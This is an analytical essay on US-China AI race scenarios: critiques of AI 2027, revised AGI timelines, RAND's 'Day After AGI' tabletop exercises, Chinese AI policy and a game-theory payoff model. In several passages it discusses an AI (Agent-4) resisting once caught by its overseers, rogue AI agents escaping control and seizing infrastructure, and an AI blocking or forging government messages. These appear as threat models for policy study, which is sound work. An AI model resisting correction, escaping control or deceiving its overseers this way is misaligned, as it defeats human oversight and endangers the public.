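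In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay, Max Harms calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". The researcher Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, would not realise it had been caught and then resist. In the team's replies, Kokotajlo agreed that this was a good objection and suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at office politics, or that the committee might restrict it before it learned of the decision. Both are possible, but they make the slowdown ending depend on a superhuman researcher missing an obvious threat.

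### Whether China would be behind

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. The AI Futures Project responded with *Why America Wins*, which is mainly about chips. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and expects these shares to change little through 2027, though the scenario gives China slightly less. China gets by with smuggled chips and some domestic production, but export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for its companies, much less than the threefold increase Aschenbrenner estimated.

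A country with five times as much compute as its rival can have a much smaller lead when the comparison is between individual projects. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google, probably the company with the most compute, has about 15% of the world's supply, OpenAI 5–10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China put 10% of world compute into one project while the leading American company had 15–20%, that company would have one and a half to two times as much. The AI Futures Project calls this comparison conservative, since it assumes that China centralises almost completely and the United States hardly at all.

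*Why America Wins* also considers whether China's larger population could make up for its shortage of chips. The team estimates that even a thousand times as much research talent, all at the level of the best human researchers, would speed up progress only by a factor of 25, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The paper argues that a Chinese advantage of two to four times would therefore hardly matter. This seems too dismissive. If progress followed a simple power law fitted to that estimate, four times as many researchers would still make it about 1.9 times as fast. The true effect would be smaller, because the estimate also assumes the extra researchers are better, but it might not be negligible.

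According to the AI Futures Project, algorithms probably can't give either country a long lead, because companies constantly learn one another's methods. They hire each other's researchers, read published papers and study each other's models, and some steal. This supports the emphasis on chips and means that OpenBrain's lead depends on keeping its competitors short of compute as well as on guarding its discoveries.

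Harms expects that China could be level with the United States or ahead by August 2027, despite having worse hardware, because its researchers would share their best algorithms while American companies would not trust one another enough to do so. If he is right, OpenBrain has no lead to use for a pause. However, Alexander later put the American advantage in compute at ten to one and growing, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. At that ratio, if American companies still had 70% of the world's compute and OpenBrain had 20%, China would have 7%, and OpenBrain alone would have almost three times as much as all of China. It could then probably pause for longer than it does in the scenario without losing its lead.

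### Other objections to the rivalry

Harms also doubts that China would "wake up" to AI as the scenario describes. He thinks it would be content to follow closely behind, and would gladly use spies to steal algorithms but hesitate to risk losing those spies in an operation to steal weights. Anyone who wanted a model as good as Agent-1 could probably download one free within months. But he says the story would hardly change without the theft, because signs that China was nationalising its AI companies would alarm Washington just as much. This is a convincing prediction of American politics, but it explains less well how DeepCent would keep up with OpenBrain, unless China's own research is as strong as he expects.

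Harms also objected that *AI 2027* has a single American leader, with other companies three to nine months behind. He thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already close together and would remain so. The team answered that most industries have a technological leader, even if only by a few months, and that an intelligence explosion would widen the gap. If Harms is right, a pause would be difficult even if China were far behind, because OpenBrain would lose to another American company within weeks. The American companies would have to agree among themselves before a lead over China was of any use. The slowdown ending avoids this difficulty by having the President merge them.

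Harms thought it fairly likely that China would at least blockade Taiwan by August 2027, which would interrupt the supply of chips to American companies. Another writer, Yitzi, imagined a timeline in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The *AI 2027* team replied that such shocks were one reason its median dates were later than those in the story. If three shocks each had a 30% chance of happening, each would probably not happen, so the story would include none of them. But if they were independent, there would be a 66% chance of at least one, so the team expects more disruption in reality than the scenario shows.

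The team was less successful in defending its picture of the American government. Harms thought it made the Trump administration too predictable. The team replied that the administration sometimes took good advice, citing its recent decision to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. By May 2026, however, export controls had loosened, which would help a real counterpart to DeepCent keep up.

Steve Newman questioned the multipliers. The team had estimated that superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI doing research, and about one year with it. Newman argued that such a large acceleration needs every part of the work to speed up by a similar amount, and that at least one part probably won't. The team endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that hard-to-automate tasks would no longer slow research once AI was better than humans at all of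 them, but that a shortage of compute for experiments could still seriously limit it. If that shortage kept the multipliers low, a small lead would matter less. At a multiplier of 2, DeepCent's two-month lag would equal four months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

Some critics worried about the story's effect on policy. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to warn readers about misalignment, but *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that a story about racing China makes a pause look dangerous. It cites an interview with Vice President J. D. Vance, who had read the scenario. Vance said he didn't know whether the government could pause, because China might carry on and Americans might end up under Chinese-controlled AI. In the race ending, the safety team loses to a similar argument. This is only one interview, and Vance may well have held the view before he read the story, but it suggests that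 an official can remember the two-month gap more easily than the danger of using Agent-4.

### How the dates moved

Forecasting a later intelligence explosion weakens the argument that America will win. The AI Futures Project agrees that China would be in a strong position if the explosion came in the 2030s, because by then China might make large numbers of advanced chips itself and could benefit from its greater supply of energy.

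When they published the scenario, the team's forecasters considered 2027 one of the most likely years for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median was 2030. In July 2025 the team noted in *AI 2027* that changes to its forecast had pushed the median back by a year and a half. In November it added a second note to correct readers who thought it had confidently predicted AGI in 2027.

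*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first year of the story with events. Numerical measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most descriptive predictions were on schedule. If that pace continued, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75% of the predicted pace.

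The forecasts were already moving earlier again, though for a slightly different milestone. This was the "automated coder", which arrives when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By then they had also begun to extrapolate from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up software engineers.

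The largest revision followed a report in early November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main finding, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, was that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, about 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

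Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A speed of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and they took 80% of that, about 0.7, as the increase. They calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down considerably. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In the original story, it arrives in August 2027. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

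The estimate behind this change is uncertain. METR's total speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed difficulty of the test questions, according to 凤凰网. If AI caused 80% of the increase, its contribution would be from 1.1 to 2.5. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public report omits the evidence.

Lifland and colleagues checked the result in several ways. Most of their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their main model, refitted to the new speed, gave a median of February 2027. These estimates agree fairly well, but several rely on information from Anthropic, so they are not independent. As recently as August, even Kokotajlo's version of the main model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. The team has not worked out why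 the model was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about its new date. Reactions differed widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, and that many people remained sceptical.

In the November update, Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights too. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China loses its last spy in August, before OpenBrain builds Agent-4, and has to train its own models from then on. With a stolen recipe and enough compute, it could keep up for longer. Lifland and colleagues now want all companies to pause, followed by an international agreement. If China's companies did not join at the start, American companies could stay paused only for as long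 as their lead lasted.

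## October 2025 to 2026: RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the president's most senior security advisers during a crisis involving AI. Their position is similar to that of the committee in *AI 2027*, where officials and company executives vote 6–4 on whether to keep racing China. The exercises have no winner. RAND uses them to find out what participants disagree about and what they wish the government had prepared.

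In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why RAND focuses on crises. They expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to specific incidents, because AGI could have enormous effects but nobody knows what form those effects will take. The government can still make plans that would help in several possible crises. This aim is more modest than MIRI's, which depends on governments building an "off switch" before they need it.

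### A two-hour meeting

A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can easily repeat it with different people. It usually has 10 to 16 players. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. In some sessions they have no official roles and draw on their own experience instead.

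Each session has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, using invented intelligence reports and public information. The players ask questions, discuss what the United States should try to achieve, and consider options that their staff have supposedly prepared. They then recommend a response to the president. In the second turn, the players receive news that is usually worse and sometimes just unexpected, and they advise the president again. At the end they look back at their first recommendation. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

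RAND adapted the format from its "Day After" method, described in a 2003 book on defence decision-making. By October 2025, Girven had counted 52 sessions over the previous year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per session, that is at least 700 places, or about 13 players each time. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since put the number of sessions in the hundreds.

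Thirteen people sharing two hours would have about nine minutes each to speak, even without briefings. That is enough to show their first reactions and disagreements, but not to work out a detailed plan.

A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts who watched the session compare notes from several groups. They look for the questions that players' advice depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the "playbooks", or prepared plans, that they wanted. The published results include these scenarios:

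| Scenario | Sessions | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a crash programme to build AGI, and an American company says it already has it |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | China suddenly takes the lead in AI for cyber operations |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Unknown attackers, later identified as rogue AI agents, take over machines and infrastructure |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus causes a pandemic |
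| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | AI causes severe economic and social disruption |

### Two Moonshots: which claims to believe

In the first turn of Two Moonshots, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support. It has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

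Both pieces of news contain a technical claim that could be wrong. The Chinese deadline may be a political target that engineers can't meet, and the American company has an obvious reason to exaggerate when it is asking for help. Predd and colleagues found that players recognised the need to judge both claims. The right advice could be very different depending on which of them were true:

| | China can reach AGI in 12 months | China needs much longer |
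|---|---|---|
| **The American company has AGI** | The United States leads by up to a year and might afford a short pause for testing | The United States has a longer lead and less reason to hurry |
| **The American company does not have AGI** | China might get there first, so the case for a crash programme is strongest | A crash programme could intensify a race that neither country is close to winning |

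The government could learn a lot by testing the American company's model, which would be much easier than checking the Chinese timetable. If the company had AGI, the United States would be ahead whether or not China could meet its deadline, and officials could focus on protecting the model and deciding how to use the lead. If the company's claim was false, they would urgently need better information about China. Testing the model first would help them decide how much risk to take abroad.

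But the players had no agreed way to test such a claim. Girven lists credible technical verification among the main needs that emerged from the six sessions, along with a way for the government to work with leading AI companies and the ability to act quickly. Officials would need the companies to cooperate with the testing, and specialists who could tell whether a high score meant a model could do useful research or was only good at the test.

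### What players would do to speed up

Players discussed what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

Some of these measures might come too late. If China needed only 12 months, a power plant or data centre that took two years to build could not help an American company finish first. It might still help afterwards, when the country with AGI would want to run many copies of it. The decision to build therefore depends partly on whether the race ends when someone first reaches AGI or continues over its use.

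Access to classified data could help an American developer sooner, but if Harris and Harris were right about Chinese spying on the companies, a hurried transfer could also give China new secrets. The government would have to improve the company's security first, which would use up some of the time it was trying to save.

Getting to AGI sooner would also cause problems at home. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) reports on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could rapidly displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing support for the unemployed. Those games concern economic disruption, but the warning also applies to a race with China. A government that helped companies reach AGI a year sooner might have a year less to prepare for the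 effect on jobs.

### How much it matters to be first

The players in Two Moonshots disagreed about how American security would suffer if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and what that advantage would be. Their views on this affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but destabilize relations with China.

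This is the gap between the rewards for first and second place in the model by Abraham and colleagues. In an invented example, first place is worth 100 and a country that holds back has a 30% chance of winning. Raising the value of second place from 20 to 80 then cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 16 to 4. If catastrophe lowers the payoff by 10, racing is favoured when second place is worth 20, but mutual restraint is stable when it is worth 80. Two players who agree about the danger can therefore give opposite advice because they value second place differently.

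Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they meant different things by AGI. Smith and colleagues explain that some people define AGI as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, while others emphasise its ability to become superhuman quickly. Someone using the first definition might think the government had years to respond to the company's news, and someone using the second might think it had weeks.

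Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Some of those procedures are needlessly slow, but others let experts challenge bad claims. The officials most convinced that they had no time would therefore have the strongest reason to skip a review in which experts could correct them.

The players who stressed safety and favoured an understanding with Beijing would have had to explain what the United States could offer China after just committing $200 billion. An American promise to delay might be attractive if the company really had AGI, but China would want proof that the company had stopped using its model for research. If the company was bluffing, the United States would be offering to give up something it didn't have, so the difficulty of verifying the company's claim could also obstruct an agreement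 with China.

### Cyber Surprise: taking or disabling a Chinese model

In Cyber Surprise, China is already ahead, at least in using AI for cyber operations. Players reportedly favoured acquiring or disrupting the Chinese model, but it is unclear how many of the six groups took this view and which option they preferred.

In most works that include theft, China steals from the United States, but here the roles would be reversed. A stolen model would probably be more useful to the Americans, because they have far more compute to run it on. They could also study it to learn which weaknesses it exploited and repair their own systems. Disrupting the model would deprive China of the weapon for a time but would not give American defenders this information.

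An American government that wanted both to copy a Chinese model and to disrupt it would have reason to copy it first, provided that it could tolerate leaving the model working in the meantime. China might not notice a quiet theft, but an obvious attack would lead it to look for the weakness and close it, making a later theft harder. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders delay their own theft for much the same reason.

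Both operations would be hardest in the situation the scenario describes, because a country with the best AI for attacking networks could probably also use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own. In Intelligence Rising, the side with weaker AI could sometimes recover by stealing because it had more cyber power, but in Cyber Surprise, China leads in cyber capability. The United States might have to rely on a human agent inside the project, or on a physical attack, which would be much more likely to lead to war.

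As critics of MAIM warned, sabotage might only delay the Chinese project, and China might retaliate before the United States had repaired its own defences. A preference for disruption among American players therefore shows that the option appeals to people in a crisis, but not that the threat would deter China or that an attack would make the United States safer.

### Did players turn to Beijing against a rogue AI?

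Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack has affected driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The players don't know who is responsible.

Their advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response, partly to prevent China from acting next in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, the United States and China would have to cooperate quickly to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading. Smith and colleagues call these responses incompatible. Washington could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking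 it to cooperate closely on computer networks.

A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals. All four groups now said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They also thought the United States should set up a back channel to Beijing ahead of time, so that both sides would be familiar with the danger before they had to act together.

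All four groups turned to Beijing, but only after the scenario had ruled out China as the attacker. Four groups is a small sample, but if only half of all such groups would make this choice, all four would do so about one time in 16. The result therefore makes it more likely that the preference is common among people like those RAND invited.

The players still saw China as a rival and wanted ways to deter it and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. In every session, at least some players argued that the United States would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and they wanted plans to develop and deploy it quickly. Chinese leaders who saw American forces on alert and American companies speeding up might reasonably wonder whether the request for cooperation was sincere.

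An attack on the AI could also cause misunderstandings. Players' ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Chinese officials could easily mistake such a pulse for the start of a war. A useful back channel would therefore need to carry warnings of specific operations as well as general information about the threat.

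Any channel between Washington and Beijing would also have to keep working during the attack. Players in one session pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. If American officials could reach Beijing only through those networks, the AI might block a message or send a false one. The two governments would need to agree on secure equipment in advance, and each would need some assurance that the other hadn't built in a way to spy through it.

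The week between the turns is probably the most dangerous part of the scenario. If the president suspected China, the United States might retaliate or move ships before learning that AI was to blame, and China would then have less reason to help. Players found measures that made sense whoever was responsible. The government could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be infected, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would protect Americans during the investigation, and most would not threaten China.

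Better investigation would help only if the other government accepted the results. Players in Robot Insurgency receive the answer in a briefing, but real American officials would have to persuade their Chinese counterparts, who might suspect that the agents came from an American company or even an American weapon. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Chinese officials suspect a trick when the Americans warn them about their AI. Deciding in advance what evidence each government would accept might be more useful than opening a line of communication without agreeing on how to use it.

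### A virus that other governments might want

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a global pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

Players disagreed about whether AI only strengthened existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally. They also debated whether the government should restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them, when it should threaten retaliation, and how much scientific and commercial progress it should give up for security.

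Their highest priority was better monitoring for new diseases and earlier warning of outbreaks. They also wanted to track the spread of AI-enabled biological weapons and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. Cooperation with China is not among the main findings, so the exercise supports the idea that a common danger would bring the two governments together much less than Robot Insurgency does. The United States could start all these measures alone, though a warning system would work better if China shared information about outbreaks.

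The difference may lie in whether a government could use the threat itself. No government controls the rogue agents in Robot Insurgency, and every government would want to stop them. In Viral Uplift, some governments want weapons like the one that caused the pandemic. A country offering to help trace the virus might also be trying to learn how to make it, so American officials would have a reason to withhold some of what they knew.

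Chinese and American leaders may likewise fear losing control of AGI and still want to have it first. In Robot Insurgency, AI has already escaped everyone's control, which removes the incentive to get it first. The exercise is therefore stronger evidence that the two countries would cooperate after an accident than that they would agree on how to avoid one. The two exercises also had different players and differed in many other ways, so the contrast can suggest this explanation but can't confirm it.

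### No Chinese team to answer back

All the players in these exercises advise the American president. They can recommend an understanding with Beijing without having to negotiate one, or an attack on a Chinese project without facing retaliation from another team. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, teams playing the two countries signed treaties, broke them and stole from each other. RAND's exercises have no team playing a second government, so they can't show how often agreements would fail or how quickly sabotage would lead to war.

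The lack of a Chinese team also makes some disagreements hard to resolve. One player may recommend talks because they imagine cautious leaders in Beijing, while another recommends sabotage because they imagine leaders who would never keep a promise. Their disagreement over American policy comes from different assumptions about China. A Chinese team would not settle which assumption is right, especially if Americans played it, but both players would at least have to respond to the same opponent.

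RAND's method can work with other governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 officials acted as members of a cabinet. These exercises are useful for comparing how countries might respond, but each group still plays a single government. RAND could add pressure from an opposing government by having two groups play opposite sides of the same crisis and letting each see what the other had done.

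AI can also play the opponent. *Red Kraken*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise that CSIS ran in July 2026. Members of the House of Representatives played the American side, and an AI agent played China. At first the agent concentrated on disrupting deliveries by the contractors that supply and transport goods for the military. When the Americans continued to defend a wide range of targets, it attacked undefended software used to forecast demand, schedule cargo and allocate transport, corrupting the information that deliveries depended on.

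This kind of opponent can expose weaknesses that players would not otherwise face. In Two Moonshots, for example, a Chinese agent could respond to American investment by trying to steal the results, or offer a freeze just as the American company claimed success. The agent's choices would still be poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. Chinese specialists could say which responses seemed plausible, and organisers could run the agent many times to see how much its choices varied.

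### A crisis already under way

RAND's scenarios also begin after the best opportunity for prevention may have passed. In Two Moonshots, the Chinese government has already committed its money and reputation to its programme by the time players can consider an understanding with Beijing. In Intelligence Rising, the best results came from early cooperation and trust built over years, which a RAND session leaves no time for. Players can identify missed opportunities by working backwards at the end, but they don't have to carry out their ideas or find out whether China would have accepted them.

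The exercises also have a short time horizon, so players assume that technology, politics and security weaknesses are much the same as today's unless the scenario specifies a change. This makes the problem easier to understand and gives officials something they could work on immediately, but it leaves out developments that could change the balance over several years, such as China producing many more of its own chips.

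RAND writes both turns in advance, so the second turn is a poor test of the advice players gave in the first. In Two Moonshots, the American company's request arrives whether a group has recommended faster development or talks with Beijing. The session can show how people react to the new information, but not whether their earlier plan made the crisis better or worse.

The analysts also ask what capabilities and plans players wanted, so an exercise is very likely to produce a list of things the government lacked. A need that comes up in very different crises is more informative. Players in Two Moonshots wanted to check whether a system was really AGI, and those in Robot Insurgency wanted to identify an attacking AI and understand what it could do. Both tasks would need technical specialists, access to private companies and quick results, so the two exercises together make a stronger case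 for building such a capability than either does alone.

### Who the players were

The published figures for Robot Insurgency show how much the groups could differ:

| Session | Current or former senior officials | Current or former government staff | RAND and other analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 11 |

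Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the last session. The other three sessions are better evidence of what policy analysts would recommend if they held senior jobs than of what officials would do. The analysts and officials agreed about cooperating with Beijing, which is encouraging because the result did not depend on one kind of player. But RAND mostly looked for people who worked on AI or national security, or who had shown an interest in AI policy. A president's real advisers might know less about AI and have stronger political reasons to avoid talks with China.

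RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency sessions from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It says donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. RAND chose the scenario, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge deciding to emphasise loss of control. The exercise is therefore not evidence that a rogue AI is likely, though it can help people prepare for one.

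Smith and colleagues say they need more sessions before they can judge which policies would be best. They also changed the scenario and the proposed responses slightly between the four sessions, so differences between groups may partly reflect those changes. They plan to run Robot Insurgency again with more carefully developed options, and some players may be able to identify the attacker quickly.

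That could test the players' explanation of what they needed. If groups with better information approached Beijing in the first turn, it would suggest that uncertainty about the attacker had been the obstacle. If they still concentrated on deterring China, distrust would be a more likely obstacle. RAND would need to run otherwise identical games with several groups that had the new information and several that did not, so that it could separate the effect of the information from differences between the players.

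## 2025 to 2026: Is China racing, and could either side stop?

Players in RAND's exercises gave different advice partly because they made different assumptions about the Chinese government, and the written scenarios also depend on such assumptions. Most assume that Beijing wants AGI and that neither country can afford to slow down while the other continues. Either assumption could hold without the other. China might have no national plan to build AGI but still have companies close enough behind to make an American pause risky. Or both governments might want AGI badly and still prefer a joint halt.

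### AGI in Chinese policy

In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities for AI, but it isn't the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it might never be.

Part of the disagreement is about how to translate 通用人工智能, which can mean "artificial general intelligence" or, more loosely, "general artificial intelligence", meaning AI with many uses. China's 2017 national AI plan used the phrase in passing, in a line about research on mathematical models and theory. In March 2026 the 15th Five-Year Plan called for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, no major national policy document had used the term since a brief mention at a Politburo study session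 in 2023. The cautious wording gives no date and favours no particular route. A contributor to the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* noted that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

Several Western and Chinese observers think the plan puts wide use of AI first. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* says Beijing is prioritizing practical applications across the economy over an exclusive focus on the most advanced models. The Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", even though Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models that month.

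The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) makes the opposing case. The city of Beijing helped found an institute for AGI in 2020 and adopted measures to support AGI research in 2023. Anhui province had a three-year plan, and Shanghai announced its own programme in April 2025. That month, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The Jamestown Foundation also argues that the Chinese government expects advanced research and wide use to support each other, in which case a plan full of applications is not evidence that China has given up on AGI.

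That last argument is a good one, but the evidence is stronger for local governments than for national policy. The Jamestown Foundation treats the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 as a set of AGI targets, but none of the passages it quotes mentions AGI. If any ambitious AI policy counts as an AGI policy, it is hard to see what evidence could show that Beijing was not pursuing AGI. The local programmes do name AGI, though some also had ordinary commercial aims. Anhui, for example, offered subsidies to winners of an AGI competition if they set up in the province.

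*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 rounds of unofficial talks between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution since 2019. Co-author Lu Chuanying of Tongji University says the United States follows a "model-centric path", which concentrates money and chips on better models, while China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state spreads computing networks, data and AI applications through the economy and leaves room for several technical approaches. Lu thinks China's path is more stable, but admits that it is costly to coordinate and makes breakthroughs hard to predict.

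Lu also writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. The essays came out in June 2026, three months after the Five-Year Plan. He may have written his essay before the plan appeared, or he may take the plan's phrase to mean general-purpose AI, which would support the more cautious translation. He still describes China's approach as a path to AGI, so he is not claiming that the country has no interest in it.

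None of this looks much like *AI 2027*, in which a centralised programme takes most of China's new chips. The documents can't rule out a secret programme, since Beijing would not announce one in a public plan. But a programme on that scale would be difficult to hide, at least from the companies that stopped receiving chips.

Chinese companies' plans may matter more than the Politburo's to an American company deciding whether to pause. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers mostly compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines, and talk less about AGI. It names two exceptions, the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both make leading models. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Such companies could overtake a paused American rival even without orders from Beijing.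 Beijing's aims matter more for a treaty, because a government that had not staked its future on AGI would give up less by restraining its companies.

### How Chinese readers received AI 2027

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine responses, most from the first few days after AI 2027 was published. Four left out the race between the United States and China. One of these, an article on the mainstream sites Sina Finance and The Paper, printed the scenario's timeline with every Chinese event removed. Another, a subtitled excerpt from a long interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, stopped before the part about the race with China.

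The other five kept at least some of the rivalry. One blogger described the theft of the model and the Chinese AI's betrayal of its makers, but called China "East Big". Another post, titled "A Science Fiction Article", had 24 views after two weeks. It covered the race, the theft and Taiwan.

The study suggests that writers probably censored themselves, and proposes watching for tighter censorship as a sign that Beijing has begun to take the race seriously. The *AI 2027* website was still accessible in China at the time, which might mean that officials did not yet see AGI as a security matter. But the scenario includes Chinese spies and the overthrow of the Chinese government, which a cautious writer would cut whatever officials thought about AGI. Censors might also ignore a website that few people in China were reading. The coverage is therefore weak evidence about Chinese policy.

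It does give some idea of how Chinese readers saw the scenario. A thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had about 155,000 views, far more than any other post with an available count. Many commenters saw the scenario as another American argument for beating China. They complained that it was biased against China, and some thought its purpose was to influence American policy.

### What first place would be worth

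CNAS also disputes the idea that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate the other. That country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power. The system would need to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might not always be possible. CNAS lists five ways AGI could change the balance between the two countries: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. Some of these could weaken the country that built it.

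If CNAS is right, a country that is good at using AI could do well in second place. Abraham and colleagues' model combines the rewards of inventing AGI with those of adopting it, but they mention this possibility as a potential extension. They cite evidence that the United States may care more about building the best models and China about spreading them. In that case, China would lose less by coming second and would have less reason to race.

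The argument is more convincing for AGI than for superintelligence. Factories, armies and ministries take years to change how they work, so a human-level system would probably not transform them before a rival caught up. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do much of the work of transforming them. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion soon after AGI can accept most of what CNAS says and still think getting there first is decisive.

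CNAS still treats coming second as a risk. It recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first, and hold an exercise on when and how to stop China from building it. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, lists military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China has AGI, among the options to study. He does not recommend an attack, and he acknowledges the risk of a general war. But a strike that could start a nuclear war would make sense only if coming second were disastrous, an assumption the rest of the report questions.

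### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. People who think the AI race can't stop often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each country does better by racing no matter what the other does.

A 2026 essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that this depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is. In its model, nothing changes if neither country builds superintelligence. If one country builds it, that country either wins or loses control of the system, and losing control is a catastrophe that is equally bad for both countries. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system affects the outcome.

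Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, a catastrophe is worth −90, and the chance of catastrophe is 5%. A country that builds alone has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 90, which is worth 5 on average.

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0 each | US −14, China 5 |
| **US builds** | US 5, China −14 | −4.5 each |

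This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by building and 0 by holding back. If China builds, the United States gets −4.5 by building and −14 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both build and get −4.5 each, though each would get 0 if both held back.

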